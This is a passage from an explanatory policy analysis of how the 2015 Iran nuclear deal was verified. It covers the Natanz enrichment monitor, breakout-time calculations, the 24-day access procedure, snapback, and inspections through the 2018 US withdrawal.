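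The hardest part of the measurement is finding B. Some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipe and emits the same 186 keV rays as the gas. Ely, Guerrero and colleagues (2021) explain in *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* that the detector cannot distinguish the two sources. In the example, a deposit that added one unnoticed count per second would raise the reading from 3.6% to 4.0%, and Iran would appear to be cheating. If analysts overestimated the deposits by the same amount, they would read gas at 4.0% as 3.6%.

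Changes in pressure make it possible to separate the gas signal from the background. Suppose the pressure in the example falls by half and the total count drops from 15 to 10.5. The drop of 4.5 must be half of the gas signal, so the full gas signal was 9 and the other 6 counts came from deposits and the room. The software does this with many readings by fitting a straight line to the counts plotted against gas density. In a test on simulated data with a changing background, its average error was below 1%.

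But the method works only when the pressure changes. For a plant that runs steadily, March-Leuba and colleagues describe an alternative that works backwards from the enrichment level the operator has declared. Relying on that level is a weakness in a device meant to check the operator's declarations. If the declared level is too low when analysts calibrate the monitor, they will mistake the excess signal for background and subtract it from every later reading. They can avoid this by calibrating against a laboratory sample that inspectors have taken themselves.

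The density calculation also depends on a trustworthy pressure reading. The agency can install its own pressure sensor or attach a device that copies the signal from the operator's gauge. Tyler (2020), in *Centrifuge Sentries*, reports that the pressure measurements generally come from instruments the plant operator controls. The IAEA mentions pressure sensors in its account of the Natanz monitor but does not say who controlled the gauge.

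If a gauge overstates the pressure, the calculated enrichment comes out too low. A reading 11% too high would make gas enriched to 4.0% look like 3.6%. To make 60% gas look like 3.6%, the gauge would have to overstate the pressure by a factor of almost 17. Inspectors would then expect the cylinders at the end of the pipe to fill about 17 times faster than they did. A false gauge could realistically hide a small violation but would be a poor way to hide a rapid push to enrich uranium for a bomb. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have tried to eliminate the need for the gauge by measuring how much the pipe expands under pressure. Their early version was accurate to about 5%, and they were aiming for 1%.

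The agency also had to protect the device when its staff were away. It put the components in sealed boxes, joined them with special tubing, and used paint that shows tampering. A computer in a sealed cabinet stores the results and encrypts them for transmission, and batteries keep the system running if the power fails. These precautions make tampering detectable, but they cannot stop a government from switching the device off. The deal provided for measurements to go to an IAEA office on the nuclear site but did not explicitly provide for a live feed to Vienna, so the agency's access to the data still depended partly on its access to Iran.

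Even a perfect monitor measures only the gas in the pipe it is attached to. Tyler warns that an operator could enrich uranium illicitly in a small corner of a large plant, and no monitor at Natanz could detect enrichment at another site. To cover the rest of Natanz, inspectors could enter every part of the main and pilot plants. The deal also required welded pipes at the pilot plant that remixed the enriched and depleted gas from the newest test cascades, so that Iran could test the machines without collecting enriched uranium from them.

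Inspectors can also compare what goes into a plant with what comes out. In another invented example, an operator feeds in 100 kg of natural uranium containing 711 g of U-235. The plant produces 10 kg of product at 3.6%, containing 360 g of U-235, and 90 kg of waste at 0.39%, containing 351 g, which again add up to 711 g. If the operator secretly removes 1 kg of the product, 36 g of U-235 will be missing. Lebrun and colleagues note that monitors on the feed, product and waste pipes could support this kind of accounting in near real time, as long as inspectors also know how much gas is flowing. Measurement error may hide a small loss, particularly at a large plant.

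A successor to the monitor may solve the deposit problem. *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes the laboratory's prototype, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor. It replaces the single sodium iodide detector with an array of smaller cadmium zinc telluride detectors. These sit behind two kinds of collimator, which are shields that narrow a detector's field of view. Each kind admits a different mixture of rays from the gas and from the pipe wall, so analysts have two equations for two unknowns and no longer have to wait for the pressure to change. The prototype is about half the size and weight of the current monitor. James Ely, who had led the IAEA team that prepared the original monitor for use, was leading the tests at a centre in the United Kingdom, where the researchers had to let deposits build up in the pipes over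 several months. The new sensor would still measure only the pipe it was attached to.

### Calculating breakout time

The monitor could detect the start of a breakout at Natanz. The number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium determined how much time governments would then have to respond. Breakout time is the time Iran would need to produce one significant quantity, 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. It does not include the time needed to turn that uranium into a weapon. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives estimates of a month to a year for that stage, and the Washington Institute cites others of up to two years.

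The work of enrichment has its own measure, the separative work unit. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the standard formula, which starts from a "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of U-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as either one comes to dominate, so it expresses how well sorted the material is. The separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

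work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the masses of the product, waste and feed in kilograms. If the plant leaves 0.4% U-235 in its waste, a typical choice, the values are:

| Material | Share of U-235 | V |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 0.4% | 5.473 |
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 4.869 |
| Enriched gas under the deal | 3.67% | 3.028 |
| Weapons-grade uranium | 90% | 1.758 |

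Because no U-235 is lost, each kilogram of product requires (0.90 − 0.004) / (x − 0.004) kilograms of feed, where x is the share of U-235 in the feed. That is 27.4 kg of feed enriched to 3.67%, or 288 kg of natural uranium. With these masses, the formula gives 63.3 units of work per kilogram of product from the enriched feed and 170.4 from natural uranium.

Iran could keep 300 kg of enriched gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. In a breakout it would use this first, because most of the enrichment work is already done. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 27.4 kg of this uranium, so the stockpile would yield 7.4 kg and require about 470 more units of enrichment work. Iran would have to make the other 20.4 kg from almost six tonnes of natural uranium, which would take about 3,470 units, for a total of about 3,940.

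Holdren gives the output of each of Iran's oldest centrifuges as 0.8 to 1 unit a year. At the lower figure, 5,060 of them produce 4,048 units a year, and the breakout takes 11.7 months. At the higher figure, it takes 9.3 months. The chapter *3. Uranium* in the Belfer Center's guide to the deal gives a breakout time of roughly one year, compared with two to three months before the deal.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

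| Assumption | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The deal's limits, 0.8 units per centrifuge | 3,940 | 11.7 months |
| The same, but 2.5 units per centrifuge | 3,940 | 3.7 months |
| The same as the first row, but no enriched stock | 4,730 | 14 months |
| The same as the first row, but ample stock at 3.67% | 1,760 | 5.2 months |

The figure of 2.5 units is Glaser's estimate for a centrifuge of this type that works well. Iran's machines had never come close to it, and the one-year estimate assumed they would continue to perform badly. The negotiators knew this and required an agreed procedure for measuring centrifuge performance. The last row shows why they also fought over the stockpile. With about 1,130 kg of enriched gas, less than four times the permitted amount, Iran could have skipped natural uranium altogether and halved its breakout time.

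The calculation also assumes that Iran could connect its cascades efficiently. They were set up to make reactor fuel, and Glaser compared two ways of using such cascades to make bomb material. An operator can change the pipes so that one group of cascades feeds the next, or leave the pipes alone and run the gas through the same cascades repeatedly. The second method is quicker to start but wastes uranium. It uses about 90 kg enriched to 3.5% for each kilogram of weapons-grade product, so Iran's permitted stock would have yielded little more than 2 kg. Starting from natural uranium, repeated runs would need 387 units of work per kilogram, more than twice what the efficient method needs. At the deal's limits, Iran would therefore have had to change the pipes to break out within a year, and inspectors could visit the cascade halls every day.

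Critics argued that Iran could cut several months from the estimate by improving its IR-1s, rearranging the cascades, exceeding the stock limit and reinstalling centrifuges from storage. Reinstalling the stored centrifuges would make the most difference. If all 11,000 were running alongside the permitted 5,060, the same calculation would give about three months. But reinstalling them would take time, and Iran would first have to remove them from a monitored hall. Iran might also have taken longer than estimated, since it had never made weapons-grade uranium and could have run into technical problems. Even specialists using detailed simulations give a range. For late February 2020, after Iran had started to exceed the limits, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

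### How often inspectors need to visit

Breakout time is the most warning governments can hope for, and they lose part of it before inspectors detect a breakout. If inspectors come once a month and rely on samples that take three weeks to analyse, a breakout that begins just after a visit could go unconfirmed for about 51 days. With daily visits and an online monitor, the delay should be about a day.

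| Breakout time | Time left after monthly visits and laboratory analysis | Time left with daily visits and the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | About 10 months | Almost 12 months |
| 3 months | About 40 days | About 3 months |
| 1 month | None | About 4 weeks |

While breakout time was close to a year, monthly inspections at Natanz would have given governments most of the breakout warning that daily access provided. Daily access was still valuable during those years because it helped inspectors notice small violations and made it harder to move equipment to a hidden plant. It would have become much more important for breakout warning later, as Iran's capacity grew. In Glaser's simulations, cascades fed with enriched gas settle at their new, higher enrichment level within one or two days, so a plant with good centrifuges and enough enriched uranium in stock can switch from civilian to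 weapons enrichment between weekly visits.

Under the deal, Iran could start replacing its IR-1s with better machines after year 10. Experts who contributed to the Belfer guide disagreed about breakout time by year 15, with estimates ranging from a few weeks to two or three months. Daily access to Natanz was due to end that year, along with the limits on enrichment and the stockpile. Inspectors would still have had the rotor counts until 2036 and the ore records until 2041, which could help them find a secret plant. But at Natanz they would have gone back to the visits allowed by the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, when short warning times made daily visits most important.

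## Access to undeclared and military sites, and who settled disputes

Daily visits and the enrichment monitor covered places Iran had declared. If the IAEA suspected a hidden plant or laboratory, inspectors needed a way to enter a building, perhaps on a military base, that Iran might say had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The Additional Protocol already let them request access to undeclared places with 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples there. But it had no procedure for overcoming a refusal, and Iran had kept the agency out of the building at Parchin for more than three years. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure with deadlines into paragraphs 74 to 78 of the deal's first annex, which the UN Security Council published with Resolution 2231.

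### The 24-day procedure

The IAEA first had to tell Iran why it was concerned about a place and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, giving its reasons and "relevant information". Iran could then propose a way to settle the question without a visit. The time limit ran from the written request. In this invented case, the agency sends that request on 1 March.

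| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IAEA requests access |
| By 15 March (14 days) | Iran and the IAEA agree on a visit or an alternative |
| By 22 March (7 more days) | If they have not agreed, the Joint Commission consults Iran and advises on what it should do |
| By 25 March (3 more days) | Iran does it |

The whole process could take longer than 24 days. Alterman points out in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that Iran had no deadline for its first explanation, which came before the 24 days began. Iran had promised to carry out the deal in good faith, so it could hardly stay silent for years, but it could plausibly ask for several weeks to consult its specialists. If Iran and the agency agreed on an alternative, the text set no clear limit on how long they could spend trying it.

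Only the IAEA could start the process. A government with a suspicious satellite image could pass it on to the agency but could not demand an inspection. This gave Iran some protection against requests meant to harass it. It also meant that a cautious Director General could leave a suspicion unexamined, a risk that Alterman thought had received too little attention. Governments could pressure the agency through its Board of Governors or its budget, nearly half of which came from the six powers. A state in the deal that failed to persuade the agency could also accuse Iran of a violation directly through the separate dispute procedure.

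The duty to give reasons also had drawbacks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* objects that the IAEA had to show Iran its evidence, although inspectors usually want to visit a site because they lack evidence. Much of what the agency knew about hidden work came from intelligence services, which might share less if they expected Iran to see it. The agency had to give Iran only the basis for its concern and the relevant information. It could withhold the rest, but the less it disclosed, the more easily Iran could call the request unfounded.

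Military sites were the most sensitive. Under paragraph 74, requests could not be "aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". The procedure restricted the purpose of a request but applied to any undeclared location, with no exemption for military sites. Alterman, however, reads it as excluding any site that Iran called military. Iranian leaders ruled out visits to military sites before and after the deal. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2015, one speaker quoted a Revolutionary Guard commander as saying that inspectors would not enter even the most ordinary military site "in their dreams". The IAEA rejected this position, and Blanc (2017) notes in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that Iran had sometimes let inspectors into military sites.

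### Counting the votes

The Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU. Each had one vote, and the EU's foreign policy chief coordinated the meetings. The commission decided most matters by consensus, so Iran could block them, but decisions on access needed only five votes in favour (EEAS, *JCPOA Annex IV*). The members had to meet within three days of a request on access. There was no quorum, so no member could stop a decision by staying away.

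Iran, China and Russia had three votes between them. The United States, the three European countries and the EU had the other five, exactly the number needed to approve a request for access. Iran therefore could not block access with the help of Russia and China alone, but the Western members could not lose a single vote. If Germany had abstained, for example, the request would have failed with four votes for and three against. A government that wanted an inspection had to win over four other members, some of which might have trade with Iran to protect. The negotiators also seem to have assumed that all the parties would stay in the deal. After the United States left in 2018, the remaining Western members had four votes and would have needed Russia or China.

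The commission's power was also limited. Its members would vote to "advise" on the means of resolving the agency's concerns, and Hibbs and Persbo infer that they would not decide what Iran had to do. Under the same paragraph of the deal, Iran would carry out "the necessary means" within three days, so it would have found it hard to justify ignoring the advice. However, the commission could recommend something less than a visit, and it could not force Iran to admit inspectors. If Iran still refused, the other parties' only recourse was to punish it through the dispute procedure.

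### What Iran could remove in 24 days

The deadline became one of the main disputes when the US Congress reviewed the deal in the summer of 2015. In *Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz's Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2015), Moniz defended it by arguing that inspectors could still request access with 24 hours' notice under the Additional Protocol, and that the 24 days were an extra deadline for cases in which Iran objected. He also cited the Kalaye Electric workshop, where Iran delayed inspectors for six months in 2003 and they still found enriched uranium.

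David Albright, a former weapons inspector who took no position on whether Congress should support the deal, was more sceptical in his testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015). He said the 24 days were a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and the few days that other negotiators wanted. He thought Iran had learned from Kalaye, where it was caught because it had forgotten to replace a ventilation duct. Starting in late 2003, Iran demolished the buildings and scraped away the soil at Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran with suspected links to military nuclear work. Inspectors who came later found no nuclear material. Iran had months to do this, but Albright warned that it could design a future site for rapid removal.

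Both arguments have some force because they apply to different activities.

| Hidden activity | What inspectors could expect to find after 24 days |
|---|---|
| A plant with thousands of centrifuges, a large uranium conversion plant, a reactor or a plutonium separation plant | Clear traces, and probably much of the equipment |
| Explosives tests that use natural uranium in place of bomb material | Uranium particles |
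| A plant with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges | Disputed |
| A small workshop making centrifuge parts | Possibly nothing, if no uranium had been there |
| Explosives tests without uranium | Possibly nothing |

Albright disagreed with Hibbs and Persbo mainly about the small centrifuge plant. He believed Iran could probably hide one built with a system to contain leaks. Hibbs and Persbo expected sampling to detect any equipment that had processed uranium, provided the inspectors knew where to look. They thought only clean, portable equipment might leave no trace, and that intelligence agencies might notice a sudden rush to remove it.

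Such a plant would also have been slow. Based on the Washington Institute's estimate of the IR-2m's output, 300 of those machines would need about three to five years to turn natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The plant could go faster with better machines or already enriched uranium, but the inspectors were counting Iran's enriched uranium. The defenders had the better argument about uranium enrichment on a dangerous scale.

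Their argument was weaker for work on the bomb itself. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, told reporters that Iran could assemble the parts of a bomb in a building of about 200 square metres and clean out a building that size in time (Washington Examiner, *Former Nuclear Inspector*). The Bipartisan Policy Center says weapons research would have been Iran's most useful secret project. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and would be free to do it on a large scale after fifteen years, but it still had much to learn about building a weapon. Such research would shorten the time Iran needed to make a bomb later, though it would not by itself give Iran one.

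Moniz was right that the Additional Protocol's 24-hour rule still applied. Albright worried that the deal's slower procedure for settling disputes might make longer delays seem normal. He suggested that governments respond as soon as Iran exceeded 24 hours, for instance by holding up nuclear exports. The procedure would also end after fifteen years. President Obama had described inspectors' access as permanent, but Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, point out that this could be true only of access under the Additional Protocol, which has no such procedure.

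### The ban on weapons-design work

Section T of the same annex banned four kinds of work that could help Iran design a bomb:

- computer models that simulate a nuclear explosion
- systems that set off explosives at many points at once, which can compress a bomb's core evenly
- very fast cameras and X-ray equipment for studying such explosions
- neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start the chain reaction

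Iran could use the detonation systems and cameras for other purposes if the Joint Commission approved and the work was monitored. The ban had no end date and went further than the NPT, which does not list the research that leads up to a weapon.

Most sections on Iran's declared programme gave the IAEA a specific task, such as counting rotors, but Section T did not mention the agency. Russia concluded that the agency had no authority to verify compliance with the section, while the Western powers and the agency disagreed. In September 2017 Amano told Reuters that "our tools are limited", because Iran had not promised any declarations or access under Section T. He asked the parties to clarify it, according to VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017), which carried the interview.

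The agency had the stronger case on the legal question. The Security Council had asked it to verify Iran's "nuclear-related commitments", and Section T is part of the annex that lists them. The access procedure also covered "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", whether or not they involved nuclear material. Blanc reported for the Carnegie Endowment that the agency believed it could do 90% to 95% of the work under the Additional Protocol, and that none of the difficult cases had yet come up.

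It was less clear how the agency would do the work. Albright and Heinonen (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, argued that inspectors should check these activities routinely, as they did at Natanz, instead of waiting for an accusation. Iran would first have to declare its relevant equipment and sites, including military ones. They noted that the agency's quarterly reports did not mention Section T until June 2017, and then only in one general sentence. Iran had acknowledged working on multi-point detonation for non-nuclear purposes and had once bought two high-speed cameras through a German broker. Albright and Heinonen found no public sign that the Joint Commission had approved the work or the cameras, and thought Iran was probably not meeting some of the conditions. But the commission's work was confidential, and they did not know whether Iran still used the cameras,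 so the lack of a public approval was weak evidence of a violation.

Blanc doubted that a declaration would help much, since Iran would probably leave things out. He also opposed an agreed list of banned equipment, because Iran could then use anything just below the listed specifications. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017), by a supporter of the deal, takes the middle position that a declaration and regular visits would be reassuring, but that inspections would realistically follow evidence from intelligence agencies. The ban made that evidence easier to use, because Iran could no longer defend detonation research by saying it was for conventional purposes. Under Section T, the research was a violation unless the commission had approved it.

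Inspectors would still have struggled to find a computer model, which leaves no particles and fits on a small drive. Amano's remark seems accurate, since the agency had the authority to investigate but depended on someone telling it where to look. The parties also had no easy way to give him the clarification he wanted. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told TASS that the Joint Commission was the right place to discuss such questions. But five votes were enough only for decisions on access. The commission needed consensus to clarify Section T, so either Russia or Iran could block a clarification.

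### Inspectors' nationality and confidential information

Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors it accepted to 130 to 150 within nine months of the deal taking effect. It would "generally" accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans because the United States has had none with Iran since 1980. The rule reduced Iran's risk of admitting spies from its main adversary. Americans could still analyse data or manage the work from Vienna, and Albright urged Congress to make sure they did.

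The rule may even have widened the choice of inspectors. Hibbs and Persbo write that Iran had previously used visas to keep out experts from some mostly Western countries, which supplied the largest share of the agency's inspectors. But the word "generally" in the rule still allowed Iran to reject individual inspectors, and Amano said in July 2015 that he would have to negotiate the details.

Iran also wanted inspectors to keep what they learned confidential. The parties asked the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, and promised to follow the agency's confidentiality rules. Iran made an exception for its long-term enrichment plan, which the agency could show to the other members of the Joint Commission. The commission's discussions were also confidential unless its members decided otherwise. An inspected state is more likely to open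 a sensitive building if it trusts inspectors to keep its secrets. But outsiders often could not tell whether the agency had asked to visit a site or whether the commission had approved a piece of equipment, which made accusations like those over Section T hard to settle.

### From complaint to snapback

If Iran refused access or broke any other part of the deal, another party could start the general dispute procedure, which Iran could also use.

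| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board, or both consider it | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the Board's opinion | 5 days |
| The complaining party decides whether to stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both | None |
| The Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief | 30 days from the notification |

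The members could extend the first stage and the ministers' review by consensus. Each side in the dispute would appoint one member of the Advisory Board, and the third would be independent, but the Board's opinion was not binding. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) explains that the procedure was a diplomatic channel, with no neutral panel that could give a binding ruling. The complaining party judged for itself whether the problem amounted to "significant non-performance".

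If Iran refused an inspection, the dispute could take 35 days after the initial 24, and the Security Council another 30, so sanctions might return 89 days after the agency's request. The Bipartisan Policy Center's figure of 54 days covers only the time before the case reached the Council, and leaves out the five days for the Board's opinion.

Diplomats called the last stage snapback. Security Council resolutions need at least nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If France had proposed new sanctions on Iran through an ordinary resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed them. The Western powers therefore did not want to give up sanctions they might never be able to restore.

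Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions the default once a state in the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted it, the six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day. France could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the continuation, even if the other fourteen members voted for it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because a veto would also block the continuation.

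Any of the six powers could start the process, but the EU could not because it is not a state, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). To block the resolution, Germany, which has no veto, would have needed a permanent member to veto it or enough abstentions to keep it below nine votes. Iran had no comparable remedy. If the others failed to deliver sanctions relief, notifying the Council could only restore sanctions on Iran itself, so its real option was to stop observing the nuclear limits.

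The deal left some uncertainty about who could use snapback and when. It required a complaining party to describe in its notification its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, but in the resolution the Council only "encourages" the parties to use that procedure. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argued that a state could therefore go directly to the Council. Russia took the opposite view when France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025, claiming that they had not followed the earlier steps in good faith (Grajewski, 2025, *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*). In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback after leaving the deal, but the Council's president refused to accept that it was still a participant.

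Snapback was also a severe penalty. It would restore all six resolutions at once, including the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium, even though the deal allowed enrichment. Iran had said it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, so a government that used snapback over one locked building might also lose the daily inspections at Natanz. The Bipartisan Policy Center feared that this would discourage inspectors from pursuing weak leads. Governments had milder options, because the deal let a complaining party suspend its own commitments "in whole or in part". Albright recommended preparing a series of steps in advance, from a formal complaint to blocked exports, with snapback as the last. The drafters also allowed time for a settlement, so sanctions relief would continue if the complaining state told the Council within the 30 days that the parties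 had resolved the problem.

Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the parties formally adopted the deal, but the access procedure was due to last until January 2031. If Iran had refused an inspection in the procedure's final five years, the Security Council would have needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

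## Inspections from January 2016 to February 2021, before and after the US withdrawal

### Implementation Day

In the three months after the parties adopted the deal in October 2015, Iranian engineers dismantled much of the country's nuclear programme while inspectors watched. At Arak they removed the calandria, the vessel that holds a reactor's fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. They moved the surplus centrifuges into storage. At the Natanz pilot plant they disabled one cascade by pulling out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for natural uranium.

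On 16 January 2016, which the parties call Implementation Day, Amano reported to the Board of Governors and the Security Council that Iran had taken every step the deal required by then. The UN sanctions resolutions ended the same day, and the United States and the EU lifted or suspended their main nuclear sanctions. The IAEA's report is a five-page checklist that follows the deal's numbering.

Most items on the list were easy to verify, since an inspector can see whether a reactor vessel is full of concrete. The centrifuge inventory was harder, because inspectors could count only the rotors Iran showed them. In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini estimated breakout time at 7 to 13 months, with the lower figure applying if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m machines. They objected to official statements that it was over a year.

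### The inspection effort and who paid for it

In remarks prepared for a Harvard audience in November 2017, Amano said that inspectors were spending about 3,000 days a year in the field in Iran, twice as many as in 2013 (IAEA, 2017). That averages about eight inspectors in the country each day, consistent with the six to twelve that diplomats reported to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Some worked from a small office at Natanz. Inspectors had put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment, and their cameras in Iran produced roughly half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide.

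Inspectors also used the Additional Protocol, which allows visits called "complementary accesses", sometimes at only two hours' notice. According to the IAEA, Amano told reporters in 2018 that inspectors had made more than 60 of these visits since Implementation Day and had entered more than 190 buildings. That is two or three visits a month, but the agency did not name the places, so outsiders could not tell how many were sensitive.

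At first, almost none of the money for this extra work came from the agency's regular budget.

| Period | Cost | Share from voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Interim accord and preparations for the deal, up to early 2016 | €15.2 million in total | 93%, from 31 countries |
| 2016 | €9.2 million | 100% |
| 2018 | €9.2 million | 55% |

The IAEA reported that Amano asked member states for predictable funding three days after Implementation Day. They partly met this request by moving the cost of the Additional Protocol and half the cost of the extra inspectors into the regular budget. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, the agency already held €6.1 million in voluntary contributions, more than the €5.1 million it needed that year, so the withdrawal caused no immediate shortage.

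### Heavy water

Iran's clearest breaches in these years concerned heavy water, which lets a reactor like the one at Arak run on natural uranium. The deal put Iran's needs at 130 tonnes, and on 17 February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes. According to the IAEA, Iran already had 20 tonnes sealed and ready for export, which left the country a week later.

The second breach was smaller but more awkward. Inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes of heavy water on 25 October, and on 2 November Amano raised the matter with Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Six days later the stock stood at 130.1 tonnes. Iran offered to export 5 tonnes, then raised the amount to 11 and shipped it on 19 November. The IAEA reported that inspectors checked the quantity at its destination in December.

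An excess of 100 kg had no military value, especially as Iran had just filled with concrete the only reactor vessel that could have used the heavy water. Governments were worried because Iran had exceeded the limit after a personal warning. Amano told the Board that such situations should not recur if the deal was to keep international confidence. AFP's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* reported that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, questioned whether 130 tonnes was a firm limit. He had a textual argument, because the deal described 130 tonnes as Iran's "needs" and said that any excess must be "made available for export", which does not quite require it to leave Iran. Iran exported the surplus anyway, and no party used the formal dispute procedure.

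### Complaints that the reports had become thinner

Before 2016, the agency's quarterly reports on Iran often ran to more than 20 pages, with technical annexes, but the first one under the deal had seven pages. It stated only that Iran's uranium stock had not exceeded 300 kg, whereas earlier reports had given the size of the stock and how much each plant had produced.

Amano said the old reports had been based on Security Council and Board resolutions that no longer existed. The agency had needed to report in detail while Iran was defying those resolutions, he argued, but Iran was now observing the new one and confidentiality was again the normal rule. *Iran's Nuclear Veil*, by the Wisconsin Project, the research group that publishes Iran Watch, argues that the agency chose to publish less, because Resolution 2231 calls for regular updates without specifying their content. That seems correct,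 since Amano's reasons allowed shorter reports but did not require them.

The parties disagreed about how detailed the IAEA's reports should be. In March 2016 the American delegate asked the Board for "robust and detailed reporting", while Russia and China were content with the existing reports, according to The Herald's *Provide reports on Iran nuke programmes, UN told*. By September the American ambassador thought the level of detail sufficient. Davenport (2016) spoke to two European officials that month for *Officials Differ on Iran Deal Reporting*. One wanted more detail because transparency would build trust, but the other said that "not every detail needs to be public". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2016) noted that Iran had been asking for less detailed reports for years.

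Outside experts could no longer check the agency's conclusions against its numbers. Governments in the deal lost less, because they had the Joint Commission and their own intelligence services. Some of the commission's decisions had also affected those numbers. Before Implementation Day, it had agreed not to count some low enriched uranium in waste towards the 300 kg limit, and to let Iran keep 19 hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) that were larger than the deal allowed. Iran could also store heavy water in Oman, still under its own control, without counting it. The public learned of this in September 2016 from the Institute for Science and International Security, not from the commission or the IAEA. The commission released some of its decisions that December.

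The agency's reports later improved. By May 2018 they listed Iran's uranium stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, broken down by chemical form. They still did not name the undeclared places the agency had visited, which made one of the main American complaints hard to answer.

### How the United States stopped certifying the deal

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, a US law of 2015, required the president to certify to Congress every 90 days that Iran was carrying out the deal and had not left any serious breach uncorrected. He also had to certify that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done, and vital to US national security. Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal, but his administration certified it in April and July 2017.

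On 13 October 2017, President Trump refused to certify the deal. He accused Iran of "multiple violations", citing the heavy water and its operation of advanced centrifuges, but the reason he gave for refusing was that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had done in return. Inspectors who count the centrifuges running at Natanz have no way of measuring whether the limit on them is worth the sanctions that a government gave up.

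Two days later, an interviewer asked Secretary of State Rex Tillerson whether Iran was violating the deal or complying with it. "The answer is really both," he said in the exchange, which The Iran Primer reproduces in *Trump Speech on Iran*. He explained that Iran had committed technical violations and then remedied them, which brought it back into "technical compliance". He stressed that refusing to certify was a step under American law and that the United States was still in the deal. The administration hoped that Congress and the Europeans would help fix the deal's flaws, perhaps through a second agreement alongside the first.

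European governments did not produce changes to the deal that satisfied Trump. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose its sanctions. The next IAEA report, dated 24 May, showed that Iran had 123.9 kg of enriched uranium, below the limit of 202.8 kg (the amount in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas), and 120.3 tonnes of heavy water. Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant and was not enriching uranium above 3.67%.

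### The American case and the replies

Trump's most substantial objection was to the expiry dates. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) argued that "even if Iran fully complies", it could soon be on the verge of a breakout. Experts' estimates for the deal's fifteenth year supported him. Amano replied that "the sun does not set on IAEA safeguards", since Iran's safeguards agreement would outlast the deal. Inspections would indeed continue, but Trump was objecting to how much enrichment Iran would legally be allowed to do under inspection. The better reply was that leaving in 2018 would put at risk limits that still had years to run.

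He also objected that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that judging Iran "by the narrow confines of the nuclear deal" missed the true threat. European governments shared many of these concerns but preferred to keep the nuclear limits and address the rest separately. The negotiators had left these subjects out of the deal in 2015, so Iran's missile tests were not evidence that it was breaking its nuclear commitments.

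Only the complaint about military sites concerned the inspections. Trump said in 2017 that Iran had intimidated inspectors into not using their full powers, and in 2018 that they had no unqualified right to enter military facilities. Amano answered that the inspectors had been to every place they needed to visit, and that whether a place was civilian or military made no difference to the agency. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017) reports that he also said the value of access to military sites was "overly exaggerated".

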